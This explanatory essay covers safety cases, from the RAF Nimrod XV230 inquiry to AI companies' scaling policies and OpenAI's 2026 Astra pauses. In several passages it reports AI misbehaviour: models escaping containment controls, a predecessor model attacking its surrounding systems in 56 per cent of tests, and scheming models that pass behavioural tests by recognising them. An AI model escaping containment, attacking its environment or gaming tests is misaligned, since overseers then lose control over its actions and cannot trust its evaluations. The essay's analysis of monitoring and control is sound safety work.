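On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official inquiry. His 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, traced the accident to design flaws some 30 years old. The RAF had had a chance to find them between 2001 and 2005, when the aircraft's original manufacturers prepared a safety case at a cost of more than £400,000, but the manufacturers missed the danger.

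Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, describes how this happened. The manufacturers did not involve the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base, few of whom knew the safety case existed. They did not properly resolve 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230. The "completed" case was still signed off during a PowerPoint session.

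According to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books, the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the aircraft were ageing and the RAF was using them more heavily than before. Fuel had leaked repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone. Years of leaks without a fire showed only that leaking fuel seldom reaches a hot pipe, so a fire was still possible.

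The RAF was right to ask for a safety case. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a case prepared with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss.

The problem extended beyond one careless team. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases, and that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case started.

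The Nimrods stayed in service while the manufacturers wrote the safety case, which probably made matters worse. A nuclear operator, by contrast, gets no licence without an acceptable safety case. The RAF was relying on the Nimrods in Afghanistan and Iraq, and an honest finding might have forced it to ground or redesign them, whereas a reassuring one let everybody carry on.

### Writing the case against

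Haddon-Cave complained that people who wrote military safety cases set out to argue that a system was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. He called the results "self-fulfilling prophesies". This is confirmation bias, in which people who want to support a conclusion notice the evidence for it and explain away the rest. Safety cases are prone to this bias because their writers know the conclusion before they start.

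His main remedy was to rename the documents "Risk Cases", so that authors would begin with the dangers. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and focused on the worst hazards. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft would help write them, in place of outside consultants. He also agreed with two safety researchers at the University of York that the documents should argue that "the risks are controlled", since no system is absolutely safe.

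He said in *Piper 25*, a speech published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, that the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. But Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name alone would probably have changed little, because a careless author can assume that the risks are controlled as easily as they can assume that the aircraft is safe.

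A more promising remedy is to have someone else attack the argument. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers of an AI safety case also read a risk case against it. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but a second document written to challenge the first could still expose mistakes.

Haddon-Cave himself did not turn against the method. He still calls safety cases "invaluable" for people who use them properly.

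### Borrowing the method for AI

Buhl and colleagues want AI companies to start writing and sharing safety cases now, even though the methods are immature, so that companies and regulators can practice. They stress that their own sketch might not be good enough even for the next generation of models. As models become more capable, inability arguments will stop holding. A company would then have to argue that its safeguards work, or that the model would not use its dangerous abilities, and nobody yet knows how to show either reliably.

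The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, made safety cases one of its research programmes in 2024. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks. They have also sketched a "control" case for a model that has dangerous abilities but also has safeguards meant to stop it from using them.

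Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and tests, such as throwing a bird into it, are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI researchers tend to rely on tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues want companies to consider hazards before and during training, for example by changing the training so that a model learns less about weapons. They also find that the cyberattack template gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

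The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer can usually predict what a thicker blade will do, while AI developers often can't predict which abilities a new model will have. They will therefore have to rely more on testing. The criticism is strongest on timing, because a company that has already paid to train a model has a powerful reason to release it, much as the RAF had a powerful reason to keep flying its Nimrods.

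### How confident the reader should be

A safety case usually ends in a flat statement, such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable risk", with no indication of how confident readers should be in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify that confidence for one small part of the cyberattack template.

That part covers what happens if a model turns out to enable a new type of attack. The company claims it would notice and take the model offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitors would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within five more, and the company would switch the model off within one day after that. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is sufficient. The argument also needs a reason to think the three claims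 together support the main one, which brings the total to seven components.

If the components are independent and all of them are necessary, confidence in the whole is the product of confidence in the parts. To reach 95 per cent overall, each part needs a confidence p such that

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993

Being 95 per cent sure of this fragment therefore requires being 99.3 per cent sure of every component. In an illustration with more ordinary figures, the evidence gave 60, 90 and 80 per cent confidence in the three smaller claims, and confidence in the whole fragment came to about 20 per cent. A full safety case has many more components, so confidence in it would be lower still.

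This arithmetic is too harsh in some ways. Splitting one vague claim into several precise ones adds more terms to multiply, so a more thorough safety case gets a lower result. The components also aren't really independent, since the same staff and budget might support all three steps. Shared causes of failure weaken layered safeguards, but here they would raise overall confidence. If the seven components were always true or false together, 95 per cent confidence in each would be enough. Barrett and colleagues add that a company could raise its confidence in a claim by finding a second line of evidence that works differently.

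But 95 per cent confidence would still be far too low for the objective in Buhl and colleagues' example. Suppose the argument has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case the chance of a disaster is one in 1,000 per year. The overall chance is then about one in 20,000 per year, 500 times the limit.

Barrett and colleagues also ran into the problem that nobody can test a model for types of attack that don't exist yet, which no formula will solve. The template relies instead on monitoring after release, so the company has to estimate the chance that its monitors would miss an attack nobody can describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that less depends on foreseeing every attack.

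They conclude that credible numbers are hard to produce, but that trying to produce them improves a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They use language models in place of a panel of human experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't ensure they are right, because a panel of similar models could repeat the same mistake every time.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

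OpenAI now wants this kind of argument before training continues, not only before release. It paused its largest planned training run in August 2026, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported, and published its guidelines the next month. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

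Ideally, the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" because each new level of ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

A Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's procedure. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. Another employee then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that undermines the case.

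These rules address several of the Nimrod's problems. The dissent report closely resembles the risk case that Clymer and colleagues suggested. The argument begins during training, as Feakins and colleagues wanted. Unlike the RAF, OpenAI has described circumstances in which the activity stops by default. The main weakness is that the leaders with a veto all work for a company that gains from continuing, although internal oversight bodies and auditors would also have access to the case.

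An aspiration also commits OpenAI to less than a requirement would. If the documentation falls short of a full safety case, as OpenAI expects, its leaders must judge how far short is acceptable. This is reasonable while nobody can write a full safety case, since partial documentation is already of some benefit to the company, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on the leaders' attitude.

In October 2026, The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported the resignation of David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. Robinson blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and wrote that sprinting from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Haddon-Cave had blamed the loss of XV230 on similar failures of leadership, culture and priorities.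 A dissent report will help only if leaders are willing to delay a run because of it.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a layered defence: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and further protections against misuse after release. A safety case would have to argue that these layers are enough together, which again raises the question of whether they would all fail for the same reason.

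### A twelvefold gap

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in 2025 that people should stop planning around strong safety cases, because they are unlikely to be ready in time. He meant cases that put the total chance of an existential catastrophe, over an AI company's whole lifetime, below about 0.25 per cent. He thinks companies have less than a 20 per cent chance of making such a case if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost all mental work.

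The company would have to show that even the most capable governments could not steal the model, and that the model is not "scheming", or pretending to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Greenblatt thinks very favourable evidence might lower his estimate of the probability of scheming to about 3 per cent, but he sees only about a 15 per cent chance of getting evidence that good.

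The company would then need further evidence to get from 3 per cent to 0.25 per cent. The strength of that evidence is the ratio of the odds before and after:

(3 / 97) ÷ (0.25 / 99.75) ≈ 12.3

The new evidence must therefore be about 12 times as likely to appear if the model is safe as if it is not (Greenblatt says 13, a negligible difference). One possible source is a control argument, which is an argument that safeguards would stop even a scheming model from doing serious harm. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that the company could not achieve a tenfold improvement this way at a cost it could bear. A tenfold improvement would still leave the risk at about 0.3 per cent.

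The target depends heavily on the other assumptions in the calculation. A scheming model would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, and if only half of all scheming models would succeed, the company would need a factor of only about 6. But the 0.25 per cent also has to cover theft, seizures of power by people, and every other model the company builds. If scheming in one model may account for only half of that 0.25 per cent, the factor rises to about 25.

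AI might speed up the missing research. Greenblatt estimates it could add about six years' worth of work before the most capable systems arrive, on optimistic assumptions. But about five of those years would come from AI systems powerful enough to need a safety case of their own, since they could sabotage the research.

Greenblatt also expects companies to go ahead without a strong safety case. A company that stopped alone could be paused for years and lose its position. He thinks a relatively careful company probably shouldn't stop, because it could use its AI to reduce the dangers from less careful ones. Planning as if companies would stop can waste effort. Researchers may design tests that would reassure everyone if a model passed but wouldn't change anyone's decision if it failed. People may also support a company because they wrongly expect it to pause. Greenblatt would prefer more work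 on evidence of danger that could persuade outsiders, and on which safeguards work best. Anthropic later moved closer to this approach by adopting risk reports, which assess the danger without having to show that it is low.

One reply is that a standard can be useful even if nobody meets it. A company that tries to write a strong safety case and falls short by a factor of 12 learns roughly how much is missing and can see whether better security or better control would help more. Buhl and colleagues consider exposing such gaps one of the main benefits of writing an explicit argument. Greenblatt partly agrees, since he thinks a company could reasonably use safety cases to direct its own safety work. Feakins and colleagues add that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risk, which Greenblatt recommends instead of safety cases.

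This reply works only if people can still see that a failed case has failed. A company that intends to release its model anyway has a reason to keep revising the argument until it appears to succeed. Greenblatt's forecast about companies' behaviour is therefore a stronger objection than his calculation. If he is right, demanding near-certainty will not stop the dangerous activity and may produce documents like the Nimrod's safety case. A rule binding every company would change this, but he doubts governments will agree on one quickly enough.

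### What behavioural tests cannot show

Laws have started to require some of the same assurances. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks. They argue that many of these call for evidence that a model has no hidden aims or will not escape control, but that companies mostly supply results from behavioural tests, which a model with hidden aims could also pass.

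Suppose an honest model passes a certain test 99 per cent of the time, and a scheming model that usually recognizes tests passes it 98 per cent of the time. The honest model is then only about 1.01 times as likely to pass as the scheming one. The company would need about 250 passes on independent tests to reach Greenblatt's factor of 12, and the tests probably would not be independent, because a model that recognizes one is likely to recognize others.

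Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if outsiders cannot check it, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough, for instance to measure bias or to show that a model has some ability. A model that writes working attack code in a test has that ability. An inability argument has to establish that a model lacks an ability, which is harder. Seth and Sankarapu think tests can support claims about narrow limits on what a model can do when the stakes are moderate, but not the claim that it has no catastrophic abilities.

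The laws may be easier to satisfy in practice than they sound. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but it sets no standard of accuracy and no method of checking. A company could comply with a diagram of the words that most influenced an answer, even if the diagram showed little about how the model had produced it. A demand like this doesn't hold back a dangerous system. The more likely harm is false confidence, since the public may believe that somebody has verified a property when a company has only filed a document about it.

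Seth and Sankarapu based the survey's ratings on their own reading of each law, and they do not claim to have proved that the gap is growing. They propose limiting the weight that laws give to behavioural tests and letting outside evaluators examine models' internals. Evaluators could, for example, train simple classifiers called probes to recognize deception from a model's activations. In one study they cite, probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones.

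Such probes would be useful but not conclusive. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probes would catch nearly all of those but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real. Most outside evaluators also lack the access needed to run the probes. Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself. For now, a regulator could make a company state which of its safety claims depend on behavioural tests alone, but no company could prove that its model has no hidden aims.

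## Company rules that stop AI development until safety can be shown

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted a voluntary policy that allowed some of its work to proceed only if it could show that a danger was absent or under control. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the part of its policy that many people had taken as a promise to pause. Six months later OpenAI halted some of its work on a new model because it could not show that the model lacked a dangerous ability.

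Both companies had been using a rule-out standard, which requires extra safeguards unless the company can show that a danger is absent. Any doubt therefore counts against the model. The inspector in the opening section who keeps a fairground ride closed follows the same principle, but these companies assess their own models.

### Anthropic's policy of 2023

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to protect a model better against misuse and theft if the model gained certain abilities, such as enough knowledge of biology to help somebody make a weapon. The policy grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, dealt mainly with chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest skills and resources. Anthropic (2026) explains that it deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better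 idea of what such models could do.

Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of the policy, had helped develop the idea with METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the main aims. He expected companies to work hard on safeguards because missing their own published standards would be embarrassing, and he hoped governments would later turn the best practices into law. METR's proposal even allowed a company to carry on if less careful rivals were going ahead, as long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

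Many people nevertheless read Anthropic's policy as a promise to stop. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for giving that impression.

### A danger Anthropic could not exclude

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. It had not found that they could do this, but the policy did not require such a finding.

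For example, suppose a team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new model could help a novice make such a weapon. It gives the model some quick written tests. A model with the ability would certainly pass, and one without it would pass half the time. If the model fails, the team can rule the danger out. If it passes, the chance rises to about 18 per cent, which is too high to dismiss but far too low to prove that the model is dangerous.

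Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly. The company supported a trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before the results come in. Nine months after the decision, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

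If the company had demanded proof of danger before adding the safeguards, its models would have gone without them for at least those nine months. If the danger was never real, the company wasted some computing and a great deal of staff time, and its filters blocked some harmless requests. Protection against even a modest chance of helping with a biological attack is worth those losses, so the rule-out standard worked well here.

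### How the policy improved jailbreak protection

The clearest benefit was better resistance to jailbreaks. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky thinks the company's researchers prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

Besides building the filters, Anthropic needed engineers to fit them into its products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. Partners offering the models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal for the whole company, some teams would have taken this work seriously and others would not, leaving the protection weak. Anthropic also published a report on the safeguards, and staff who later wanted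 to loosen them were often told they would have to explain the change in the next update.

This is an insider's judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and nobody can check it directly. Within months of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies, and some companies later built similar filters for biological weapons. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its policy set an example, but companies may have had other reasons to build such filters. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the goal deserved so much of Anthropic's energy.

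### Targets out of reach

The results for security were more mixed, partly because staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought even skilled employees with authorized access should be unable to steal a model, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought the standard did not cover such insiders. In that case, he says, Anthropic probably met it even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its computers. The limit slows theft because a model's files are very large.

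The higher levels were a bigger problem. People at Anthropic generally understood them to require protection against government-backed hackers, and its leaders thought models might well reach the abilities that would trigger these levels within two years. But a RAND report had concluded that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers was "currently not possible". Karnofsky therefore believes that Anthropic could have complied only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would have been similar.

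In his account, nobody worked harder because of these targets. Staff could either gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he would run faster by aiming for a personal best than by aiming for the world record.

The targets also created the pressure on risk assessment described in the opening section. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down. That could badly damage the company and, Karnofsky thought, would do the public little good. Such pressure is most dangerous when the evidence is ambiguous, because an assessor can then reach the convenient answer without ignoring any clear result.

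Karnofsky is an interested party because he had pushed for the change for about a year and works for Anthropic, which benefits if its own rules no longer threaten its business. RAND's judgement supports his claim that the highest security targets were out of reach. His testimony about pressure is also fairly credible because it does not flatter his employer. But it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the threat of a pause, since the company could have kept it and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line.

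He has reservations about relying on outside reviewers. If a reviewer reached an unreasonable verdict, Anthropic would find it hard to dispute it publicly because the evidence would be secret. Anthropic would also struggle to find reviewers without conflicts of interest, since many of its employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviews. The new policy requires outside review only for extremely capable models, although Anthropic had already begun trials of such review.

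### The grey zone

Karnofsky's other main argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot yet show that it is high. A rule-out standard applies as soon as a company enters this zone, while governments and rival companies are unlikely to act until the risk can be shown to be high.

Anthropic had hoped the zone would be narrow. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade others to act too. For biological weapons, however, Anthropic had spent nine months in the zone when it changed the policy. It acknowledges that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for industry-wide action.

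A company that pauses in the grey zone does so on evidence that convinces hardly anyone else. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused, it would have looked deluded and alarmist, and some rivals would have seen a chance to raise money and recruit staff. METR's escape clause would not have helped much, because to use it Anthropic would have had to announce that its work was unsafe, and it did not know whether that was true.

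This is a good argument against a long pause by a single company, but not against less drastic measures. For example, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 filters while it was in the grey zone, without needing to convince its rivals first. The argument is much weaker against a law that binds every company, because competitors could not take advantage of one company's caution.

### What version 3 changed

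Version 3 of the policy, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding requirements are now in the second part, which Karnofsky says resembles the regulation of medicines, with developers free to choose how they make the case that risks are low. Anthropic therefore still recommends something like a rule-out standard for everyone, but no longer promises to follow one if its rivals do not.

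The company now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, and the company describes them as ambitious but achievable. One is to develop largely automated attacks on its own systems that find more weaknesses than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Another is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

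Every three to six months, Anthropic will publish a report describing the level of risk, however high, and any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the industry. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must also explain what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Karnofsky expects staff to write more honestly when a bad finding no longer triggers a severe penalty.

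Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made them easy to meet, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. Openly giving up the old structure was better, since standards that were easy to meet would have given the public the same false confidence that the Nimrod's safety case created.

An honest report protects people only if somebody acts on it. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the policy forces a report or a roadmap to be good. He is relying instead on committed employees, public embarrassment and comparisons between companies. He thinks the old policy also depended mostly on these, because in his view Anthropic never really put its safety targets ahead of every other objective.

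### The objection about trust

Critics reply that a company's promise means little if the company can withdraw it before it becomes inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had "previously agreed to pause development" and then softened that language. People who relied on the old policy when deciding whether to work for Anthropic, or whether it needed regulation, had reason to feel misled, even though the policy had always allowed revisions.

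The new policy gives Anthropic more discretion, so the policy's value depends more on whether people trust the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the company's record justifies its strategy because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not. He also considers its best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and thinks that by racing to build it, the company encourages others to race too.

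Another critic, quoted in a comment under Karnofsky's post, had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments but was sadder that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility over government regulation, as Amodei had for some time. Karnofsky had written that he was disappointed by how little interest there was in strong regulation, but he took the political climate as given. The complaint is a sign of lost trust, but it doesn't show that the new policy was a mistake.

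Whether dropping the commitment reduced safety depends on whether Anthropic would have kept it. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, the old rule distorted risk assessments and would never have stopped the dangerous activity. Otherwise, Anthropic gave up a real protection. He wrote this in February, and OpenAI's policy faced a test that summer.

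### OpenAI's Astra model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have such safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached this threshold. After only a few days of results, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet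 meet stricter security requirements.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. A significant number of other Astra jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research would move first. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

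OpenAI says the work caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but the only figure it gave is that monitoring uses roughly 20 extra units of computing for every 100 units monitored. This extra computing will still be needed after the pauses end.

The rule-out standard was not the only reason for these pauses. OpenAI was also responding to security incidents in which its models had escaped their containment controls, and it later said the two-week pause followed one of these incidents. It reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as the announcement suggests, the pause began before that conclusion. The framework more clearly explains the restrictions on Astra itself.

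The rule also requires OpenAI to stop only the development work that lacks adequate safeguards, which allowed the company to keep training smaller models and restart jobs one at a time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

### What OpenAI needed to restart

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. It continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

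The evidence of danger was strong, and within 25 days the assessment changed from "cannot rule out" to a firm yes. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Since it might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI tried it on 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that could take control of a computer when the browser opened a single file.

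The evidence that the safeguards were adequate was weaker. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also used classifiers, investigated suspicious accounts, and gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced abilities.

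OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack the systems around them instead of solving a very hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. Astra's result is encouraging, but a model that recognized the tests could get the same result.

The framework is therefore much stricter about when safeguards become necessary than about when they are good enough. A doubt is enough to require them, but OpenAI may proceed once it judges that it has "sufficiently" reduced the risk. An internal safety group gives advice, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. The people who decide whether the safeguards are adequate work for a company that wants to release the model, and the same is true under OpenAI's later guidelines on safety cases.

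### The September pause and the new rules

OpenAI again paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the improvements OpenAI made after the first pause had not been enough. The second pause began 23 days after OpenAI had judged its new security requirements good enough to restart the large run.

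But the partial measures introduced in August also helped catch the problem. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the job. In August the company had said that after the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI has since built a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if researchers have not built an off switch into their own programs.

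OpenAI had already said in August that its framework was too narrow and needed to change. eWeek reported this as an admission that the company's safety rules were out of date. OpenAI published its guidelines on safety documentation in September and set out the wider system in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

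The November document also says that OpenAI cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. The company now trains frontier models without internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. This approach is meant to limit the damage if a model misbehaves, so it doesn't require proof that the model is well behaved.

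OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends the same attitude to governments. It says that "perfect" must not become the enemy of "good", and asks them to adopt the safeguards that people already agree on and strengthen them with experience. This is sensible advice if governments do strengthen the rules later. But OpenAI would have to follow those rules, so it also has an interest in keeping the first ones modest.

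### Anthropic's delay in November

When OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Anthropic's position soon changed, and in September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all AI companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and its protection against theft, and would extend the delay if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model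 that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. No fixed threshold forced the delay, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause, Anthropic chose to hold back a model because its safeguards were not yet good enough.

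The effect of the six-week delay is harder to determine. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues during that time, although he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it in place as AI took over more of the research.

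These estimates measure how much later the danger will arrive, but Anthropic mainly wanted to be better prepared for it. If the company used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay would be worthwhile even if it didn't slow progress.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether that happened. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have reached a point in its normal cycle when it would have done other work anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. In early September Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. A fixed rule has an advantage here because OpenAI's framework was public, so people could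 compare what the company did in August with what it had said it would do.

Amodei still thinks that stopping altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. Another reader of the post, RogerDearnaley, illustrates why a company might believe this. Suppose AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic helps develop it quickly, but only 60 per cent if Anthropic leaves the race to others. Stopping would then be worthwhile only if it were likely enough to make everyone slow down. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, stopping would need more than about a 57 per cent chance of bringing one about.

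The weak point of this argument is the assumption that Anthropic would do better than its rivals. At most one company can be right in believing this about itself, but if they all believe it, they will all continue developing AI.

Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown, with an international agreement, because it doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe. But it opposes rules that block a model until its developer shows it is safe enough, and would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about which models to block are unavoidable with the current science of risk assessment. A regulator can measure computing power without settling those disputes, although a limit would also slow harmless research.

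### Why one rule led to action and another to retreat

The outcome seems to have depended more on what each rule required a company to do before it could continue than on whether OpenAI was more careful than Anthropic. Anthropic also acted on a danger it could not rule out, in May 2025. It relaxed its requirements only for the higher levels, which it had not yet reached.

In May 2025 Anthropic could continue by turning on filters it had already developed at a reasonable cost. In August 2026 OpenAI could continue after several weeks of work on security and monitoring. Anthropic's higher levels, as people understood them, required defending against governments, which RAND thought impossible at the time. A company can accept a delay of a few weeks as a normal part of business, but a pause that might last years threatens its existence.

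OpenAI's rule was easier to meet partly because it was vaguer. "Sufficiently" reduced risk could mean almost anything, and the September pause suggests that OpenAI had set the level too low. A rule with a clear and demanding target would have given better protection if OpenAI had obeyed it, but OpenAI might have changed the rule instead, as Anthropic did.

The kind of danger also affected how long the grey zone lasted. A cyberattack either works or fails, and OpenAI could test this on its own computers within weeks, so it got through in 25 days. Anthropic was still in the grey zone after nine months because testing whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon takes months of laboratory work, and nobody can run the most realistic version of the experiment. Evidence about hidden aims may take even longer to gather, since a deceptive model could pass every test.

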